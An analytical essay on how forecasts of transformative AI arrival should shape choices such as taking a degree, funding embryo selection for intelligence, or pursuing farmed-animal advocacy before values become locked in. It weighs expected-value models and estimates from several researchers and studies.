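Levin gives two reasons for the extra weight, neglectedness and tractability, which he condenses from Greenblatt's. If AI takes longer to arrive, many more people will probably turn to the problem, including world leaders, and existing efforts will have more time to pay off. If it comes soon, people can target their work more precisely, because they probably already know which countries, companies and politicians will matter and roughly which techniques the developers will use.

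Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) modeled the argument from neglectedness in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He started with a problem whose difficulty is almost entirely unknown. Each doubling of total effort then adds about the same chance of solving it, so the value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to the total the problem will ever receive. An extra researcher-year raises the chance of success ten times as much for a problem that will get 100 researcher-years as for one that will get 1,000.

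He compared safety work for AI that arrives within twenty years with safety work for AI that arrives in twenty to seventy years, using estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By their median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and the late problem would receive ten times as many resources in total. Work aimed at early arrival was therefore about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3), even though early arrival was much less likely. The leverage ratio, which leaves out the probability, is 15, but it compares periods decades apart.

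The same reasoning gives a rough check on Levin's factor of three. Suppose AI arrives at the end of either 2028 or 2032, and the total amount of safety work ever done grows at a steady rate. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community, from which many AI safety researchers come, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates, the total would be 1.5 to 2.4 times as large by the later date, so work would have 1.5 to 2.4 times as much leverage if AI arrived at the earlier one. Growth of 5 percent a year is enough to pass the break-even weight of 1.2. Reaching three takes growth of about 32 percent a year, unless the other reasons also contribute.

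However, Cotton-Barratt built a second model that is more favorable to work for late arrival. In it, work today also attracts more work later, so a 1 percent increase in all the work done so far remains a 1 percent increase permanently. The value of additional work then depends on how much work each problem has already received, not on when the world needs the solution. With the median estimates, work for late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work for early arrival. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models, and his colleagues' estimates varied enough that using a different person's might reverse the answer.

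An entry-level job in a policy office probably fits the first model better, since its main product is the work itself. Spending the same two years recruiting and training others would fit the second.

A separate reason is that threats are harder to predict the further away they are, a problem Ord called nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He thought it quite plausible that specialised research done too early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it might address the wrong risk or the wrong part of it. Experts surveyed at the time gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI. Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on deciding what to do, improving skills and building a movement, followed by more direct research. One of his examples of improving skills was a university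 degree, which he thought people should take early in their careers.

That decade ended in 2024. The same reasoning now supports direct work on AI that may be a few years away, although it still counts against detailed research on AI that arrives in 2045. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for a degree because a graduate can work on whatever proves important. Levin similarly says in a footnote that a master's is reasonably useful if AI does not arrive before 2029, whereas research aimed at late arrival may by then be both out of date and less neglected.

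Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists neglectedness and predictability, and adds option value as a third reason. People who prepare for early arrival can change their plans if AI turns out to be slow, but those who prepare for late arrival cannot recover the lost time if it comes early. This is why the third choice in Levin's example, working first and studying later, does well.

### Reasons to favour late arrival

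Option value has an exception that matters a great deal for broad work, which is that some projects can't be rushed at the end. Delaney notes that some have to happen in sequence, such as certain international agreements, and others pay off only after years of compounding, such as building a movement. If these projects are worth doing in case transformative AI arrives late, people have to start them now, and someone whose talents suit them has to count on having the time.

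Career capital, the skills and standing that make someone more effective later, works in the same direction. Many people in AI safety are still junior, and will have far more influence if transformative AI takes ten or fifteen years to arrive than if it takes two. Levin leaves out this growth by assuming that a person's impact is the same every year. Delaney thinks people already working at the leading AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is.

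Politics may be a further reason, since anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept AI safety regulation will expect a better chance of success under a later government. How much this matters to a policy student depends on the country. Delaney thinks American policy work matters on nearly all timelines, but policy work in China and in middle powers matters more on medium and long ones.

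People who agree that early arrival is more dangerous can still disagree about whether to give early scenarios more weight or less. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the risk comes from unusually early scenarios, so work to prevent it should concentrate on those. But if catastrophe is very likely, the early scenarios may be nearly hopeless, and it is better to work on slower ones, where success is still possible.

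Delaney refers here to a logistic model of success, in which effort makes the most difference when the odds are about even. In that model, the effect of a little more effort is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of catastrophe. If p is 50 percent when AI arrives early and 10 percent when it arrives late, the products are 0.25 and 0.09, so work aimed at early arrival has 2.8 times the leverage, which is close to Levin's weight. If p is instead 90 percent for early arrival and 50 percent for late, work aimed at late arrival has 2.8 times the leverage. People who disagree about the general level of danger can therefore reach opposite weights.

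Delaney also considers that most of the expected value may lie in the very best futures, which may be easier to reach when people have more time to prepare. Overall, he finds the reasons for focusing on early arrival a bit stronger, and suggests planning for "30th percentile timelines", meaning the date by which AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving. On Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord reported it, that date is about the beginning of 2029, just after Levin's student would have graduated. On Ord's own forecast it is around 2033, and the degree loses only slightly. Delaney accepts that choosing a single percentile is very simplistic.

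### Avoiding takeover and improving what follows

Taylor and MacAskill divide the question according to what the work is for. One way to improve the long-run future is to make AI takeover less likely. Another is to make the future better if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing someone from using AI to stage a coup or by improving how a society reasons. They call the results takeover impact and trajectory impact:

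**Takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover**

**Trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover**

Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 80 percent, and a future without takeover would be worth 0.2 on average, where the best achievable future is worth 1. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Raising the value of the future without takeover from 0.2 to 0.21 adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The figures are invented, but they illustrate that preventing a takeover is worth less if the future that follows would fall far short of the best achievable one.

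Arguments for focusing on early arrival usually consider only how much risk people can remove. Taylor and MacAskill add that the value of a future without AI takeover may also depend on when transformative AI arrives. They compare three scenarios, in which AI systems fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and set aside how likely each one is.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds transformative AI, in a world without binding international agreements or large government spending on safety. In the 2035 scenario, the United States is still the more likely leader, but China has a substantial chance, and AI as capable as today's has had a decade to spread through the economy. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and takeoff is probably slower.

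A slower takeoff gives institutions more warning of problems and more time to use AI to solve them. Longer timelines also allow eight to eighteen more years of progress in fields like science and philosophy. But they also leave more years in which engineered pandemics or a great power war could happen before anyone has AI capable of preventing them, and they make it more likely that authoritarian countries will control more of the future.

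### Two sets of estimates

To see how these effects balance, each author estimated the chance of avoiding four kinds of failure. The first is extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than twenty people control nearly all the world's resources. The others are a different global catastrophe, too few people having values good enough to lead to a near-best future, and a failure to reflect on those values or to trade with people who hold others. Each estimate is conditional on avoiding takeover and the earlier failures on the list. Multiplying the four chances gives the value of the future without takeover, assuming nearly all the value lies in near-best futures.

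| Chance of avoiding failure | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Too few people with good-enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Failures of reflection or trade | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
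| **Value as published** | **0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14** | **0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043** |
| **Product of the four rows** | **0.210 / 0.275 / 0.157** | **0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042** |

Taylor's published figure for her 2045 scenario is 0.14, but it should be about 0.157, the product of her four factors. MacAskill's 2045 figure is also off by one in the last digit. The published numbers make 2035 about 93 percent better than 2045 for Taylor and 58 percent better for MacAskill. Correcting the errors changes these advantages to about 75 percent for Taylor and 62 percent for MacAskill. Both authors' rankings stay the same, with 2035 highest.

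Taylor's reasons for the first row explain much of the pattern. She puts the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other country can resist it, at 10, 30 and 50 percent across the three dates. If that happens, she expects extreme concentration of power about half the time. The chance of an American advantage falls from 85 to 55 to 35 percent, and the chance that such an advantage would lead to a coup falls from 22 to 10 to 7 percent. Most of the danger therefore comes from a coup in the United States in 2027 and from a Chinese lead by 2045. At the middle date, the risk of an American coup is lower than in 2027, and the risk from a Chinese lead is lower than in 2045.

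MacAskill's values are only a fifth to a third of Taylor's, mainly because of his third row, where he gives some weight to the idea that very few values are good enough, perhaps only those of people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism. His lower values have little effect on the choice of date, which depends on the ratios between the columns, but they greatly increase how much there is to gain from improving the future. Someone who expects a future without takeover to achieve 4 percent of its potential has much more reason to work on trajectory impact than someone who expects 20 percent.

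The authors have serious doubts about the exercise. They describe several of the numbers as "illegible guesses" and think their simplifying assumptions are too strong. Beforehand, they thought longer timelines probably led to better futures. Afterwards, they said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They had not fully appreciated how much a greater chance of Chinese dominance would count against late arrival. They think the main lesson is that people should consider the value of the future as well as the risk of takeover, and that the particular figures matter less.

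### Which dates suit which work

On the published estimates, the 2035 scenario is about 1.3 times as valuable as the 2027 scenario for Taylor and 1.5 times for MacAskill. Someone working against takeover therefore has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they can cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points for every point they could cut in the 2035 scenario.

Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. For them, 2027 has more leverage. Funders probably do better to focus on 2035, because money is hard to spend well quickly. A new organisation needs time to hire and train people, and tens of billions of dollars would be difficult to use before the end of 2027. A slower takeoff might also give funders a long period in which to pay for human-level AI researchers, a workforce they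 could expand far more easily than a human one.

They conclude that work against takeover probably has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years, with direct work suited to the early part of that range and funding to the later part. If AI takes more than ten years, they think work on trajectory impact probably has the most leverage.

The main argument for the second half of that conclusion is about survival. Taylor and MacAskill expect AI takeover to be less likely on longer timelines because there will be more safety research, and a slower takeoff will let people use weaker, trusted AI systems to check stronger ones. But they mention that today's AI may be unusually safe because it learns from human writing and so acquires a deep understanding of human values, which a later kind of AI might not acquire.

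They are unsure whether people could improve the future more on long timelines or short ones. More time would bring better ideas and more resources, but the AI safety community might no longer be as close to the leading companies as it is now, especially if governments or Chinese firms take the lead.

A better chance of survival is, by itself, a fairly weak reason to prefer late arrival. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 70 percent in 2027 and 90 percent in 2045, a given improvement to the future would be worth only about 1.3 times as much in the later scenario. It could be worth three times as much only if the chance in 2027 were below one in three. Someone with an unusual amount of influence at an AI company today could easily see that influence shrink by more than a factor of 1.3 by waiting. The authors call their recommendation tentative, and it should probably apply mostly to people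 without such influence.

Levin's student can adjust the weights to the work they plan to do. Suppose they want to help prevent takeover, and that Levin's factor of three measures only how much more risk people can remove before 2029. Dividing that factor by 1.3 to 1.5, to account for the more valuable future in 2035, gives an early weight of about 2 to 2.3. This is still well above 1.2, so they should start work.

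If the student wants to protect democratic institutions from an AI-assisted coup, or to improve how governments make decisions, the early weight might be close to one or even lower. The degree would then be the slightly better choice. Much of this work is broad, and the case for hurrying into it is weaker than for AI safety. But the degree's advantage would still be only a few points on Greenblatt's figures, so a good job offer in 2027 could easily be worth more than the place on the course.

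## Embryo selection for higher intelligence

Embryo selection for higher intelligence delays the benefit by a generation, compared with two years for a master's degree, because the people who would do better work as a result have not been born yet. Supporters accept the wait because intelligence helps with almost every problem, including ones nobody has foreseen.

### What one round of selection adds

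Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the DNA and test results of very large numbers of people. The couple can then implant the embryo with the highest score.

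The gain depends on how much the embryos differ and how many there are:

**Expected gain = k × s**

Here s is the standard deviation, among siblings, of the part of IQ that the score predicts. The factor k is how many standard deviations the highest-scoring embryo tends to be above the average, about 0.56 with two embryos, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred.

Later writers have built on the estimates in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper sets s at 7.5 IQ points, half the standard deviation of the whole population. At that value, choosing the best of ten embryos adds 11.5 points on average, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a summary of the paper. The formula gives the same figure, and it gives 4.2 points for the better of two embryos and 18.8 for the best of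 a hundred.

These gains assume that the score captures all the genetic differences between siblings, which no real score does. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that selecting the best of ten embryos using scores based on common variants could gain at most 9 IQ points. Researchers who simulated selection with the scores available in 2019 found a gain of at most 3 points (Medical Xpress, 2019).

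Companies now sell embryo screening for intelligence, and prominent Silicon Valley investors fund some of them (Vesoulis, *Unnatural Selection*). According to a reader's comment in Aporia, the online tool of one company, Herasight, shows a gain of about 7 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. *How to Make Superbabies*, by two founders in the field, gives about 6 points for ten embryos and only 11.5 for two hundred, and concludes that adding embryos will never produce very large gains.

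Critics accept gains of roughly this size only as an upper limit. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulated 100,000 families using the best score that association studies could ever produce, and also found a gain of about 6 points from selecting among ten embryos. That is less than the 8 points by which one person's result typically differs between two tests. The company's figure is slightly above this critic's limit, which assumes a score the critic considers much stronger than today's.

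A gain of 6 IQ points from embryo selection would do little for the long-run future unless a great many parents used selection. Suppose 10,000 American children a year were born this way, and their scores otherwise matched the general population's. About 33 more of them would score above 145 than without selection, while about 4,900 of the roughly 3.6 million children born in the United States each year will score that high anyway.

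### Repeated rounds

Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger effects from combining selection with a second technology, making eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm within six months, cross these to make new embryos, and select again. Several generations of selection would then fit into a few years, with no children born in between.

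If each round added 11.5 IQ points, five rounds would add about 58 and ten would add 115. The real total would probably be smaller, because selection uses up genetic variation. Beren Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, mentions that average IQs could theoretically reach the 300s or higher. Nobody has tested people with anything like these genomes, so adding up effects measured in ordinary people is a large extrapolation.

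*New Paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, suggested that repeated embryo selection might be one of only two ways to raise human intelligence enough to change the odds of safe AI substantially. The other was to emulate whole brains on computers. But MIRI did not know whether the change would be for the better. Smarter people might be wiser about AI, or they might speed up its development more than safety research, which is harder to divide among many people.

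### How long it takes

One round of selection is already available, but repeated selection still needs a way to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. The EA Forum's entry *Iterated embryo selection* gives 2033 as the median Metaculus forecast for the first birth from such cells. The table adds ten rounds of six months each. It assumes that it takes five years for enough parents to choose either method and that the steps do not overlap.

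| Step | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the method | 0 years | 7 years |
| Extra rounds in the laboratory | 0 | 5 |
| Uptake (assumed) | 5 | 5 |
| Pregnancy and birth | 1 | 1 |
| Growing up and training | 20–25 | 20–25 |
| **Total** | **26–31 years** | **38–43 years** |

Uptake may take longer than five years. The EA Forum entry lists surveys in which only 13 to 28 percent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, although approval of IVF rose sharply after the first IVF baby was born in 1978. Even parents who pay for screening may want it for something other than intelligence. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly discusses why most of them do not simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

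Critics of *New cause area*, a post proposing this work to effective altruists, objected that the work revives eugenics, drives away people from groups that eugenicists persecuted, and could lead societies to treat unselected people as inferior. The author replied that he opposes coercion and racism and wants parents to choose freely.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But nobody knows how to make adults much more intelligent, and each experiment might take months or years, so developing a method could itself take decades.

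### The chance of being in time

This section assumes about 30 years for one round of selection and 40 for repeated rounds. The table interpolates Ord's forecast on a logarithmic scale of years, between his 50 percent chance at about 12 years and his 10 percent chance at 100. Linear interpolation would give higher chances, 42 and 37 percent, but it fits badly with a forecast that puts so much probability in the near future.

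| Forecast | In time at 30 years | In time at 40 years | How many times better than instant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reported it | under 10% | under 10% | more than 10 |
| Ord | 33% | 27% | 3.1 and 3.7 |
| Benson-Tilsen, 2023 | about 75% | about 65% | 1.3 and 1.5 |

Kokotajlo's published percentiles stop at 25 years, when he puts the chance that transformative AI has still not arrived at only 10 percent. Millidge expects the full effects of human enhancement in the last decades of the century, later than the dates used here. On Ord's forecast, a project that finished in 2080 would have about a 22 percent chance of being done before transformative AI arrives.

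The last row comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who used to work at MIRI (Mother Jones, 2026). In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), he gave AGI a 3 to 10 percent chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and a further 40 to 45 percent chance over the following 45 years or so, though he had little confidence in these numbers. The table uses the midpoints of these ranges and a straight line between them. Some of the gap between the rows exists because he defines AGI as something more extreme than Ord's transformative AI, a system that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon afterwards.

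### Preparing for late arrival

Benson-Tilsen now works on speeding up reprogenetics, his term for technologies that let parents make genetic choices for their future children. In his *FAQ* (2026), he concedes that this work is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he doubts anyone should be more than 80 percent sure it will. He thinks today's systems get most of their ability from copying knowledge that people produced. He also thinks using AI in AI research mainly speeds up coding, while the missing ideas have to come from elsewhere.

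METR's finding that progress inside Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed counts against the second point, since METR was estimating overall progress. It doesn't show whether faster work will solve the remaining problems. In any case, few forecasters hold the view he attacks. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, interpolated in the same way, gives only about 79 percent for the next fifteen years, though his November revision would raise this.

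Benson-Tilsen also has an argument for readers who reject his dates. If everyone correctly believes that AI will probably arrive within ten years, and each funder supports only the few projects that look best given that belief, then projects that would help in thirty years get no money. A sensible division of the total would give them some. He asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety or the third to work on speeding up human intelligence amplification.

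People can't put off work on embryo selection until they know whether AI will arrive late. If they wait until 2040, the first children born through it will not be doing research until the 2060s, however much money is available by then. Most targeted projects can expand faster. Benson-Tilsen regrets not starting this kind of work a decade ago, when he was working on alignment instead.

*The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) estimates the value of an earlier start. It assumes that enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment for the first 20 years after the method exists. They then have to complete ten successive stages of research, which take an average of two years each. It also assumes a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe each year, so the median time to catastrophe is less than 14 years. In this model, having the method in five years instead of ten reduces the total risk by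 2.3 percentage points.

That is a large reduction for a project that will probably come too late. On the same assumptions, the enhanced researchers finish in time in only about 10 percent of cases if the method arrives in five years, and in 8 percent if it arrives in ten. The 2.3 points are the difference between these two figures before rounding. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* makes the same point with fixed dates. Saving the world in 40 years instead of 50 cuts the risk by about 5 points if the yearly chance of AGI is 5 percent, and by about 1 point if it is 10 percent.

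### When the project becomes competitive

The model assumes that catastrophe is certain unless the plan succeeds, and that enhanced people will solve alignment if they have enough time. Benson-Tilsen says both assumptions need correcting. The plan also depends on at least three other conditions: the biology has to work safely; enough parents have to use it and enough of their children have to choose this problem; and the extra intelligence has to reduce the danger from AI. If each condition has a one in three chance of being met, the 2.3 points shrink to less than 0.1, before accounting for the chance that AI would have gone well anyway.

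The third condition is the most disputed. Benson-Tilsen thinks that alignment requires more ability than building AI does, because researchers can easily measure whether a system has become more capable but not whether it will stay safe as it improves. If so, more people of very high ability would help safety most. One critic answered that the heads of AI companies are already very intelligent, but that this has not made them reason well about the danger. Benson-Tilsen tries to answer the worry in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He remains unsure but thinks the work is likely to help.

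Another reply to *New cause area* called the work a "secondary strategy", worth some money as a hedge against uncertainty about the future. How much it deserves depends on how good it would be if it came in time. On Ord's forecast, a three-year targeted project has a 90 percent chance of being in time. If repeated selection would be twice as good as such a project, it is competitive for someone who sees at least a 45 percent chance that AI will arrive after the mid-2060s. The required chance is 30 percent if selection would be three times as good, and 9 percent if it would be ten times as good.

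Benson-Tilsen's comparison of the third person with the 3,000th suggests a much larger advantage. If the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model, the third person adds a thousand times as much as the 3,000th. But Benson-Tilsen also argues that reprogenetics has strong momentum, because work in stem-cell laboratories, fertility clinics and genetic databases is advancing for other reasons. Much of the necessary work is therefore not neglected, and a thousand is far too high. Forethought adds that the AI safety field may be crowded by 2045, which would reduce what the new researchers could add unless they could do things nobody else can.

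Suppose neglectedness gives the project a hundredfold advantage. After multiplying by the three one-in-three chances, the project is 3.7 times as good as the targeted one, so choosing it requires a credence of about 24 percent that transformative AI will arrive after the mid-2060s. Ord's 27 percent is just enough, but Kokotajlo's figure of under 10 percent is far too low. If the advantage is only fiftyfold, the required credence rises to 49 percent, and only Benson-Tilsen, of the three forecasters in the table, would still choose the project. All these inputs are guesses. The case is stronger for a stem-cell biologist with little to offer alignment research, who would give up much less by working on something slow.

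## Farmed animal advocacy and the values AI may entrench

Changing how people think about farmed animals may take as long as raising a new generation of researchers. If transformative AI arrives first, most of that effort would seem wasted. But some advocates see AI's arrival as a reason to do this work. They expect AI to bring lock-in, entrenching values so firmly that later generations can't change them, and they want people to hold better values before that happens.

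### Fast and slow work for animals

*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, a forum post for funders of global health and animal welfare, distinguishes fast work from slow work. Fast work helps immediately but stops helping when the money runs out. An example is paying people to eat fewer animal products, if they go back to their old diet afterwards. Slow work, such as improving animal welfare laws, does some good in its first year and continues to help for many years. The arrival of AGI could cut off those later benefits.

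In the post's main example, the best fast project does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much in the long run. The post's model calculates how much to spend on each kind every year. When the median date for AGI moves from 2040 to 2030, the model allocates more money to fast projects. If funders learn that AGI is a year away, they should spend everything on fast projects.

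Slow work can still be better on fairly short timelines. Suppose a slow project produces one unit of benefit a year for twenty years, or until transformative AI arrives if that is sooner, and a fast project produces five units at once. If we interpolate the forecasts as before, the slow project's expected benefit is about 13 units on Ord's forecast and 8 on Kokotajlo's, as Ord reported it. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, the fast project is better only when that chance is about 20 percent or more, which puts the median arrival about three years away. In practice, funders would move some money to fast work before the chance got that high, because the best slow projects can use only a limited amount.

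A law that helps from its first year is a favourable example. A campaign to change attitudes might achieve very little in its first decade, and Kokotajlo's forecast gives only about a 30 percent chance that transformative AI will take longer than that to arrive.

In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025) applied a similar discount to companies' promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens. An existing estimate for a Polish charity used a median of 37 years for how long such pledges would stay relevant. A rough allowance for AI reduced this to 9 years, which removes about three quarters of the benefit if each year counts equally. They suggested that advocates could ignore any benefit more than ten years away, but called this very simplistic.

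Lewis Bollard, a grantmaker in farm animal welfare, thought this went too far. He described six possible versions of 2050 and argued that McDonald's cage-free policy would still matter in three of them: one where the company survives radical change, one where AGI matters about as much as the internet, and one without AGI. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI and animals, gave the first two almost no chance and the third a 15 percent chance. He thought there was a 65 percent chance that no physical humans would be left, mostly because everyone would have died.

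Some projects are quick enough to avoid most of this dispute. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, looked at a charity that supplies machines for stunning shrimp before slaughter and usually delivers them within eight months of an agreement. He estimated that its work would keep 84 percent of its value if only the first ten years counted, and 34 percent if only the first five did.

For a longtermist, such gains matter mainly if they also change how people or AI systems treat animals later.

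### The argument from lock-in

The opposite argument begins with a suggestion in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that people could use AGI to make commitments that bind indefinitely. Whoever builds a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, must also decide whose orders or which written constitution it follows. If the system gives its owners control of the world, that decision could shape everything that comes after.

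The people making this decision will probably draw on values they already hold. *A list of feasible transformative AI x animals interventions* describes the view that present values are so bad for animals that preventing their lock-in matters most. If so, even a modest improvement in those values just before lock-in could affect animals for as long as the lock-in lasts. This would be a trajectory impact, an improvement in a future where people survive.

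Whether early lock-in makes a campaign more influential depends on how quickly the campaign changes attitudes. Suppose it changes them immediately and the effect then fades by 5 percent a year. About 60 percent of the effect remains if lock-in comes after ten years, more than four times the 13 percent that remains if it comes after forty. If the campaign instead takes twenty years to change attitudes, it achieves nothing if lock-in comes after ten years, while about 36 percent of its effect remains if lock-in comes after forty.

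Clatterbuck and her co-author at Rethink Priorities used animal advocacy as an example when arguing that AI does not make other work useless. If AI would otherwise expand factory farming, and advocacy makes AI friendlier to animals, then the approach of AI makes advocacy more important. They described such work as building "levers that reach across the paradigm shift", a phrase from Vaintrob and West.

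In the original essay, the paradigm shift separates a fairly normal era from one that AI has transformed. A lever across the shift is something people do before it that has a predictable effect afterward. Vaintrob and West knew of no strong levers like this, but they wanted researchers to look for some, especially ways to prevent bad lock-ins. They advised treating a project's effects after the shift as worth roughly nothing unless somebody could give a specific reason to expect them.

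They also rejected the argument that a tiny chance of improving an enormous future is enough. They thought that in a world that strange, a project without such a reason could as easily do harm as good. This objection applies to general appeals to the importance of values, and advocates can answer it only by showing how a particular change would survive.

### Three routes

#### Training data

One route is the text language models learn from. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested how models judge 1,003 statements that discriminate against animals, covering 44 species as well as practices such as hunting and wearing fur. The models often recognised the statements as speciesist but rarely judged them morally wrong.

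How a model judges statements may not predict what it buys for a customer. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) had ten models book trips for users who never mentioned animal welfare. One user wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the model could choose among seven options, including a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls and a flamenco show.

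There were thirteen such scenarios, each in four versions that varied the prices, ratings or order of the options. Three runs of each version gave 156 results per model. Choosing at random would have avoided the harmful options 65 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7 percent of the time, and the other nine models did so only 19 to 40 percent of the time.

The comparison with chance may make the models look worse than they are. The researchers deliberately made a harmful option the closest match to each request, so a model that gave users what they asked for would score badly. They had no results from human travel agents, who might also have booked harmful options such as the bullfight.

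The researchers then changed the instructions to describe a travel company that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. The models avoided harmful options more often, by 17 to 77 percentage points and 48 on average, even though the instructions didn't specify which bookings to avoid. If future systems respond the same way, the people who write their instructions may matter more than the systems' default attitudes.

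Results also varied greatly between activities. On average, the models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 percent of the time. They did better on activities where welfare concerns made up a larger share of searches, news coverage and Wikipedia text, with a rank correlation of 0.58. The total amount of welfare discussion was not significantly related to the results.

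Ordinary campaigning might therefore influence models by changing what people write about a practice. But a correlation across thirteen activities is weak evidence for this, and the researchers could not see the models' training data.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) changed the training data directly. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 3,000 artificial documents that linked being a helpful and honest assistant with compassion for other beings. None of the documents contained an instruction to care about animals. The model scored 77 percent on a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on compassionate answers to questions. The first model was also trained on about 27 times as much relevant text, so the format of the documents may not explain the whole difference.

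This advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Companies train models much more than this before release, though they could also use far more documents. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a follow-up, found that the loss depends on the subject of the later training. If compassion doesn't survive one model's training, it is unlikely to reach later models without repeated effort.

#### Company principles

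A second route is the written principles that companies use to train their models, often called constitutions or model specifications. Advocates can ask a company to add a sentence about animals, and the next model may behave differently within months. Vaintrob and West thought such a change might last if developers copied the principles into later systems or used current models to produce training data for future ones.

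They considered both fragile. Future developers might train AI in a completely different way, or remove principles that annoy customers, such as one that makes a model refuse to explain how to cook veal. A long-term commitment from a company would be worth more than a change to one model's constitution. Even then, competition between AI systems might determine how they treat animals, much as a farmer today may care about animals but be unable to afford to treat them better.

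#### Law

Laws might last longer than a company's principles. Brazilek and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists "risk to non-human welfare" as a systemic risk. The code doesn't require companies to use any particular test for this risk, but it gives advocates a text to build on.

Law could also entrench harm to animals. Vaintrob and West mention that the US Department of Agriculture has instructions to buy surplus farm products. If AI systems enforced a rule like this indefinitely, farms could go on raising animals after people had stopped wanting the meat. Even a law that sounds kind to animals could harm them. West's example is a declaration granting all beings a right against disruptive genetic modification, which might prevent people from breeding farmed animals that feel less pain.

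Forethought proposes that major new laws should expire after a fixed period, such as twenty years, unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson proposed a similar limit of nineteen years. An expiry date keeps a mistaken law from becoming permanent, even if nobody yet knows the right policy. It also puts good animal welfare laws at risk, so advocates would have to decide whether they trust future legislators more than present ones.

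### Would AI end factory farming anyway?

Early moral change would matter less if AI made factory farming obsolete. In March 2026, participants in the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* debated whether AGI that goes well for humans will also go well for animals. Much of the disagreement was about cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells without slaughtering animals.

A reply to Häberli (2025), in *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, quotes forum user RobertM, who expects aligned AI to make better and much cheaper meat without animals. He thinks that if a few people still wanted real farms, preventing suffering on them would cost almost nothing. But he also thinks that if AI could plausibly lock in values that cause vast animal suffering, preventing this should take priority over almost everything else advocates do for animals in the long run.

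Clatterbuck and her co-author doubted the technological fix because they thought that building the factories would take years, that many people would refuse the product, and that meat companies would use AI to defend their business. An AI aligned with what most people want today might even make factory farming more efficient. One commenter replied that AI could design much better production methods and that investors could pay for many factories at once, so construction might take only a couple of years. Clatterbuck and her co-author agreed that their point about factories was a weak part of their case, and said the main question was whether social and legal barriers would remain.

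In *AI and Cultivated Meat*, a more detailed study from Rethink Priorities, Moulange and McAuliffe (2026) examined these barriers one by one. They expected AI to help within five years with designing cells and nutrients, scaling up the science, and matching the taste and texture of meat. They thought it might partly help with production costs and regulatory approval, but would probably do little about political bans, and that its effect on consumers' attitudes was unclear. Conventional meat producers can also use the same tools, and have more data and money to do so.

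These findings assume that transformative AI does not arrive within the five years, so they apply to a different situation from the one RobertM describes. *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI*, a Rethink Priorities post, concedes that most of its conclusions would fail if superintelligence came soon after AGI.

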